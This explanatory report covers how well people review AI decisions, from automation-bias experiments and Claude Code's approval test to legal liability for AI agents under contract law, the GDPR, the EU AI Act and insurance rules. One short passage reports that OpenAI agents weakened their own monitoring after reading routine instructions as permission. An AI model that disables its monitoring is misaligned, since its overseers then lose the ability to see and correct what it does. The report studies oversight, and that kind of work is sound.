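The AI label is a fairly small part of the problem, because teachers left nearly half of the three-point error in place on average even when the harsh grade came from a colleague. But the direction of the label's effect matters for insurance, where a harsh grade corresponds to a refusal or an underpayment. If clinicians behave like these teachers, they are somewhat more likely to leave an unfair refusal in place when it comes from software than from a colleague. The effect appeared mainly among younger,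 better-educated and more technologically confident teachers, whom an employer might otherwise consider ideal reviewers, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

The evidence from court paperwork is more favourable to AI advice. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the person sued usually does not reply. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check whether the debt collector has met more than a dozen legal requirements, and the files average 55 pages. The researchers audited 92 randomly chosen requests for judgment and found six with defects that should have stopped the case. The court had granted all six, with no AI involved. Because six cases are so few, the true catch rate could be as high as 39%.

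The researchers then had 66 law students review such cases, with or without an AI assistant that recommended a decision on each requirement and quoted the relevant lines from the file. The students had up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. They relied on some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have avoided, but caught most of the assistant's errors. On six of the seven requirements, they were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though these differences could be due to chance.

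The law students could use quotations to check an answer more easily than CORA's users could. If the assistant says the last payment was on 4 December 2022, a student can read the quoted line and know whether that is true, but an accurate quotation from a dermatology textbook may not settle which disease a patient has.

### Approving one command after another

Approval before action is weakest when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users by default to approve each command before it ran. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check called auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly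 dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Only six of the commands that testers refused got past the automated check, so adding human approval of every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published the test to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a practice environment, and a developer whose own customer database was at risk might have read the requests more carefully. But Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of such requests, which is consistent with habitual clicking. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, finds it easy to believe that users tire of reviewing requests, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode protects against prompt injection.

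Many users had already stopped approving individual commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with its models. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

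Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves each step can refuse it and rarely needs to interrupt. But the figures don't measure whether the interruptions came in time, or how many errors led to no interruption. The change may also have little to do with trust. In a passage reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default setting, so some users may simply have taken a while to change it. People who dislike the agent presumably also stop using it long before their 750th session.

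People who intervene only when something goes wrong need monitoring that works. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers OpenAI's report in October that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring.

### Remedies for weak review

#### Planted errors and blind audits

An employer can measure *c* by adding known errors to the reviewers' queue, provided that the planted errors can never take effect. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience reviewed an AI's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had altered 26 of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The reviewers knew that the AI could be wrong but did not know that anyone had planted errors. They caught 44% of the altered scores and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones.

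If every false alarm became a wrong decision, reviewers like these would raise a 5% error rate to 12.3%. They would reduce errors only if the agent was wrong more than about 18% of the time. A firm can avoid many of these added errors by getting a second opinion when a reviewer objects, as Doctronic does with disputed renewals, rather than treating the objection as final.

Planting errors measures how attentive reviewers are, but none of these experiments tested whether it also makes them more attentive. The measurement also needs a reasonable number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 20 of 50, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%.

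Random blind audits, in which the auditor doesn't see the earlier conclusions, instead measure how many errors remain after review. In the Los Angeles audit, three trained assistants independently examined each of 188 cases, and the majority view counted as correct. Each examination took about 14 minutes, for a total of roughly 130 hours, which is little time for a court that receives up to 30,000 requests a year.

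Making every reviewer work blind would take far more work and might not be enough. CORA's users wrote down their own answers before seeing the AI's, but they abandoned the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. Redoing all the work also removes most of the reason for having an agent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people asked to oversee an AI grader began by regrading every test themselves, but on reflection found it more realistic to check only some.

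#### Smaller caseloads

In Anthropic's test, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the most direct evidence here for limiting caseloads, although the test didn't try out a limit. Testers who click without reading reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the drop may partly reflect a larger share of these testers in the later figure.

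A limit alone would also not be enough. With a 5% error rate and an *f* of 1%, reviewers have to catch 19% of errors before they do any good, and even the testers' early catch rate was lower than that. Time per case also matters, because doctors who sign refusals in batches, as Cigna's reportedly did, could miss nearly every error even with a short daily list.

Asking reviewers for fewer, larger decisions may work better. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans it proposes. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but the higher rate suggests that people read the plans. An insurer could ask a handler to make one decision on a whole claim instead of approving each of its seven steps separately.

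#### Reasons, sources and warnings

Showing reviewers the AI's reasons has a poor record of helping them catch errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two earlier experiments on this. In one, visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice. In the other, explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnosis presented, even though the explanations contained errors.

Sources can help physicians accept a correct answer, but they can also make a wrong one more convincing. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA's, and in 23 of 25 if they didn't. These groups are small, and the physicians judged the support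 themselves, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Sources are probably most useful when they are exact quotations from the case file, as in the Los Angeles experiment, because the reviewer can check the fact itself.

General warnings are easy to give and can help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people who had received a warning picked up less of an AI's bias. In one experiment, 93% of the warned group said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the unwarned group, although both groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. But knowing about the risk doesn't remove it. Wrong advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan, even though they had taken a course on the subject.

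Warnings about individual cases also seem promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians reviewed six cases, again with deliberate errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgement of three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

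The trial tested the cues together, so it can't show which of them helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models not sharing ChatGPT's mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that different models often fail the same questions, so a wrong recommendation could still get a green light, which could make a physician less careful than having no light.

### What reviewers do besides catching errors

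Supporters of human review can reply that the formula omits much of what reviewers are for. A person can hear an appeal from someone whose circumstances don't fit the form. Some of the Greek teachers asked in their comments whether an AI would know that a student had been ill or had a learning difficulty. Three in four of the comments that expressed reservations were about individual circumstances or other ethical concerns, which a more accurate grader wouldn't necessarily resolve. Reviewers' corrections can also show developers where an agent goes wrong, and when a reviewer is named, the patient has someone who must answer for the decision.

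Not all of these benefits require a person to approve every case. An insurer could move staff from routine approvals to calling customers whose claims it is about to refuse, which would help people who would never have appealed. Developers learn little from reviewers who agree with nearly everything, and would learn more from a blind audit of a few hundred cases.

Making a person responsible for a decision is also less useful if that person thinks the responsibility lies elsewhere. In the experiment by Goulas and colleagues, teachers who considered the AI grader responsible for its decision tended to correct its harsh grade less. They were asked about responsibility after grading, so their views may have been a justification for the grades they gave rather than a cause of them. An employer could test this cheaply by telling half of its reviewers that the decision is theirs alone and comparing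 how many planted errors each half catches.

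## Legal responsibility for what an agent does

Some of the Greek teachers held the AI grader responsible for its harsh grade. An AI agent can't be legally responsible because it can't own money or be sued, so a person or company has to pay for its mistakes. The company that uses the agent usually pays, at least at first. Whether it can pass the cost on depends mostly on its contracts. A few laws also limit which decisions the company may leave to software, or require it to show how people oversee those decisions.

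### Statements and contracts that bind the company

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot much simpler than today's agents. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 in total. Air Canada then refused a refund because its policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, excluded claims after travel.

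According to the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers needn't check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

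The ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. An employee represented Air Canada, which didn't explain its main argument or produce the contract terms it relied on. Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care. Suppose an insurer tests its telephone agent thoroughly, but the agent tells one caller in 100,000 that a policy covers floods when it doesn't. The insurer could argue that it took reasonable care, and the caller might then have to rely on contract or consumer law.

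#### Orders that nobody reviewed

Ordering goods or hiring a truck through an agent creates a contract. The main US rule on such contracts is section 14 of the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. As enacted in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, it allows two companies' software to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the software did. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the act. A broker therefore can't escape a booking merely by showing that no employee saw it.

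The act calls such software an "electronic agent" but treats it as a tool of whoever uses it. It gives special protection to people who make mistakes when dealing with machines. If a customer types 100 instead of 10 into an online shop that offers no chance to correct the order, the customer may cancel by acting promptly and returning the goods. A company whose own software makes the mistake does not get this right and must generally rely on the ordinary law of mistake. It has a better chance of cancelling if it and the other company had agreed on an error-detection procedure that would have caught the mistake, and the other company failed to use it.

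UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for trade law, has published a model law and guide with more detailed rules for countries to adopt. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it, even if the result was unexpected. A court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A company can't excuse breaking a rule merely because it used an automated system. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

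Under an optional article, the other party may not rely on an action by the system if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. Suppose a freight broker's agent misreads twelve pallets as two and quotes $200 for a load that normally costs $1,100. A shipper who regularly pays $1,100 should realise that something has gone wrong, so it couldn't hold the broker to the price. But the broker would have to honour a $1,000 quote caused by a smaller error, because the shipper would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

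Deciding what the other party knew is harder when that party also used software. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange let a trading program sell at about 250 times the market price. The court examined what the programmer had known and intended when writing the program. It found that the programmer had no knowledge of a mistake, so the exchange had been wrong to reverse the trades. This approach works for fixed rules, which a programmer chose in advance, but less well for a language model, whose developer never considered the particular deal. UNCITRAL discussed a rule on how to determine a user's state of mind, but left the question to judges.

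Companies can avoid some of this uncertainty by settling these matters in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms they could use, although the European Law Institute had not approved the May version.

### Decisions made entirely by software

A company with a valid contract may still not be allowed to let software decide about a person. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

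The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the company generally needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

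Refusing an insurance claim probably counts as a legal effect, since it denies the customer money that may be due under a contract. Under a special German rule, insurers may make automated decisions when they grant the customer's request, or when they apply binding fee rules for medical treatment and let the customer challenge any refusal. This gives insurers a clear legal basis for automatically paying a claim in full, but a partial payment is less straightforward because it also refuses part of the request.

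#### Decisions that rely heavily on a score

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

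The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the agency would have had no duty to explain a decision to the applicant, and the bank couldn't have explained the score because it didn't know how the agency calculated it.

The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose software scores insurance claims. If handlers nearly always refuse claims with a high fraud score, the vendor may be making automated decisions even though a handler signs each refusal. The court gave no percentage for "strongly", and a high agreement rate isn't conclusive, so an insurer would do better to show that its handlers catch planted errors.

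The court added a duty to explain in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that such a person is entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a bare formula isn't enough. Companies that use agents built on language models could have trouble meeting this duty, because a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. If ordinary code makes the final decision from a few recorded facts, the company can explain that step exactly.

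In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The United States has no general equivalent, only limits that apply to particular professions and decisions, such as the state laws that let only clinicians issue health insurance refusals and the licensing rules that Utah had to waive for Doctronic.

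### Oversight that a company must be able to show

#### US insurers

US states regulate insurance separately but coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, and about half of the states have since issued a version of it. The bulletin mostly applies existing law, so an insurer that settles claims unfairly breaks the same rules whether a clerk or an AI agent decided the claims.

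Under the bulletin, each insurer should also keep a written programme for its use of AI, including in claims. The programme should name who is responsible, describe how the insurer tests its systems and checks for errors and bias, and match the controls to the harm a system could cause. It also has to cover software from vendors. Insurers should examine it before buying and, where appropriate, secure the right to audit the vendor. Regulators can ask to see all of this during an investigation.

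In 2026 the NAIC and twelve states piloted the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires that lets regulators question insurers more systematically. Its four parts cover how much an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them. Regulators can use the answers to decide which insurers to examine more closely.

Neither document sets a minimum accuracy or a minimum share of decisions that people must check. A questionnaire can't show whether an insurer decided claims correctly. The Illinois examiners could judge that at Lemonade only because they reworked a sample of paid claims.

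#### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act applies its main oversight duties to systems it classifies as high-risk. The developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

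Few of the agents in insurance, freight and care coordination are high-risk under the Act. Annex III lists the relevant uses, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explains them with examples.

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance | Yes, point 5(c) |
| Handling claims in private health insurance | No, according to the Commission |
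| Pricing or claims in car, home, travel or pet insurance | No |
| Deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and healthcare, if a public authority or someone acting for it uses the system | Yes, point 5(a) |
| Sorting emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or triaging emergency patients | Yes, point 5(d) |
| Ordering stock, quoting freight prices or tracking parcels | Generally no |

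The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of official examples, places claims management in health insurance outside point 5(c). It explains that checking whether a claim is valid, or how much to pay, is different from assessing risk or setting a price. This fits the wording of the Act, which mentions only risk assessment and pricing. The exclusion is harder to justify on grounds of harm, since a wrongly refused operation can hurt a patient more than an excessive premium. The Commission acknowledges that claims systems might affect people's enjoyment of their health insurance.

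Whether a system is high-risk can depend on who runs it. The Commission gives the example of software that assesses applications for healthcare and determines whether an outside body should examine them in depth. Under point 5(a), this software is high-risk even if an employee decides whether to forward an application. A European version of Medicare's WISeR pilot would probably be high-risk too, because its private reviewers would be acting for a public authority. But a private health insurer could use similar software on its own customers' claims without any of the high-risk duties.

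Point 5(a) has an exception for software that only summarises medical reports, provided that the employee must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Reading only the summary wouldn't meet that condition. The condition would be useful for private insurers too.

Telephone agents are harder to classify. A routine call after cataract surgery isn't emergency triage, but the Commission counts some chatbots that trigger emergency medical services as high-risk. An agent that qualifies as a medical device can also be high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to certify it.

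Freight software can become high-risk because of its effect on workers. The Act's employment category includes AI that a ride platform uses to cut drivers' pay automatically because of low ratings, but excludes the example in the Commission's draft of a courier company's AI that looks for parcels off their expected route and alerts an employee.

These examples aren't binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission presented the drafts on 19 May, with comments due by 23 June, and that there is no formal timetable for adopting them.

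#### When the EU's rules apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including life and health insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. An insurer that launches a pricing system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, and would have a reason to put off major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

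Much of the rest of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026 under the consolidated *Article 113*. That includes a duty on developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. A hospital in the EU that introduces a telephone agent can't let patients believe a nurse is calling.

#### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It is voluntary, so a company can't be fined for ignoring it, but it addresses agents more directly than the NAIC's bulletin or the AI Act.

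Under the framework, companies should limit an agent's risks before launch, for instance by restricting which tools and data it can use. They should name the people responsible and choose the points at which a person must approve an action, such as a payment or another step that is hard to reverse. They should also test and monitor their agents, and give users the information and training they need. The framework warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether human oversight works. It doesn't set a passing standard for that check, which a company could carry out with planted errors or blind audits.

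### Who bears the loss

A company that has paid for its agent's mistake can try to recover the money from the software vendor, the developer of the underlying model or its own insurer, though each may have a good reason to refuse.

Vendors usually limit their liability by contract. Business software terms commonly cap it at about a year's fees and exclude lost profits and any guarantee that the output will be correct. The customer also has to show that the software was at fault, while the vendor may blame the customer's instructions, data or spending limits. Fault is hard to prove without access to the agent's logs or without knowing which version of the model was running.

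An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses from a particular kind of claim, can shift more of the cost. Several large model developers indemnify business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce, but this doesn't cover an insurer's losses when its agent overpays insurance claims. Parties with more bargaining power tend to get better terms. Doctronic agreed to cover Utah's costs from the prescription trial, but its terms at first set a low cap on what patients could recover.

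Companies often have no contract with the model's developer, because they buy from a vendor that pays the developer. UNCITRAL's model law doesn't address this, since it leaves claims against suppliers of automated systems to other law.

People who suffer physical harm have more options. In the EU, a new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If defective software leads a telephone agent to miss the signs of a blood clot, the patient could sue the agent's developer, and possibly the maker of a defective component such as the model, without proving negligence. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it won't help a company whose agent bought the wrong goods.

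#### AI exclusions in insurance policies

Businesses normally insure against injuries and damage to others, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage arising from generative AI. For directors' and professional liability policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI.

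Insurers worry that a faulty model could make the same mistake at thousands of companies on the same day, leading to many claims at once. They also have few past claims to base prices on.

The words "arising from" could cause disputes. Suppose a freight broker's agent reads a carrier's documents, a scoring model ranks the carrier first, an employee approves the booking, and the truck later injures someone. The insurer might say the injury arose from generative AI, while the broker might blame the driver or the employee's decision. A broker that faces large claims over its choice of carriers needs to settle this wording before it renews its policy.

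These exclusions are optional, so a company may be able to negotiate them away or buy separate cover, as Doctronic did with its malpractice policy for AI. It isn't clear how many businesses now have an exclusion in their policies.

### An unwanted order for AUD 100,000 of stock

Suppose an agent at a Melbourne retailer should order 100 heaters at AUD 100 each but orders 1,000, for AUD 100,000. The supplier's software accepts the order within a second. (The figures are invented.)

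The contract is probably binding. Australia's electronic transactions laws, like the US act, don't let a company escape a contract just because no person reviewed it. An order is normally an offer until the supplier accepts it. If a person at the supplier had taken a day to reply, the retailer could have withdrawn the order in that time, but automatic acceptance removes that chance.

The retailer could still argue that it made a mistake. Australian courts generally require more than an unusual order before they cancel a contract on this ground. The supplier must have been aware of signs of a serious mistake and have deliberately tried to keep the retailer from noticing it. Software that accepts every order is unlikely to meet that test. Under UNCITRAL's optional article, the retailer would need to show only that it couldn't reasonably have expected the order and that the supplier should have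 known this. If the retailer has bought 100 heaters every autumn for ten years, an order for 1,000 in December might be suspicious enough. But if the vendor had warned the retailer that its agent sometimes misreads quantities, the supplier could reply that the mistake was foreseeable.

Nothing prevents the retailer from automating this decision completely. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from automated decisions about them, and an order for heaters isn't one. No regulator is likely to demand proof of oversight either, because the retailer isn't an insurer and ordering stock isn't a high-risk use even under the EU's AI Act. Singapore's framework, which is only advisory, would recommend human approval for an order this large.

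The retailer therefore bears the loss first. The loss is less than AUD 100,000 because the retailer has the heaters. It needed 100 of them, so the surplus 900 cost AUD 90,000. If the supplier takes the surplus back for a 15% fee, the retailer loses AUD 13,500. If the supplier refuses and the retailer sells the surplus for 60% of what it paid, it loses AUD 36,000 plus storage costs.

If the vendor charges AUD 2,000 a month and caps its liability at a year's fees, the retailer can recover at most AUD 24,000 from it, and only by proving that the vendor broke the contract. The retailer probably has no contract with the model's developer. Its general liability insurance wouldn't normally pay, with or without an AI exclusion, because it covers injury and damage to others. The retailer may well do best by asking the supplier to take the heaters back, since the supplier presumably wants the retailer's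 orders next year.

A spending limit of AUD 20,000 in ordinary code would have stopped the order. But if the limit had failed, it would have given the retailer little protection against a supplier that did not know about it. The retailer could also have put the limit in its trading terms and required a named employee to confirm any larger order before it took effect.
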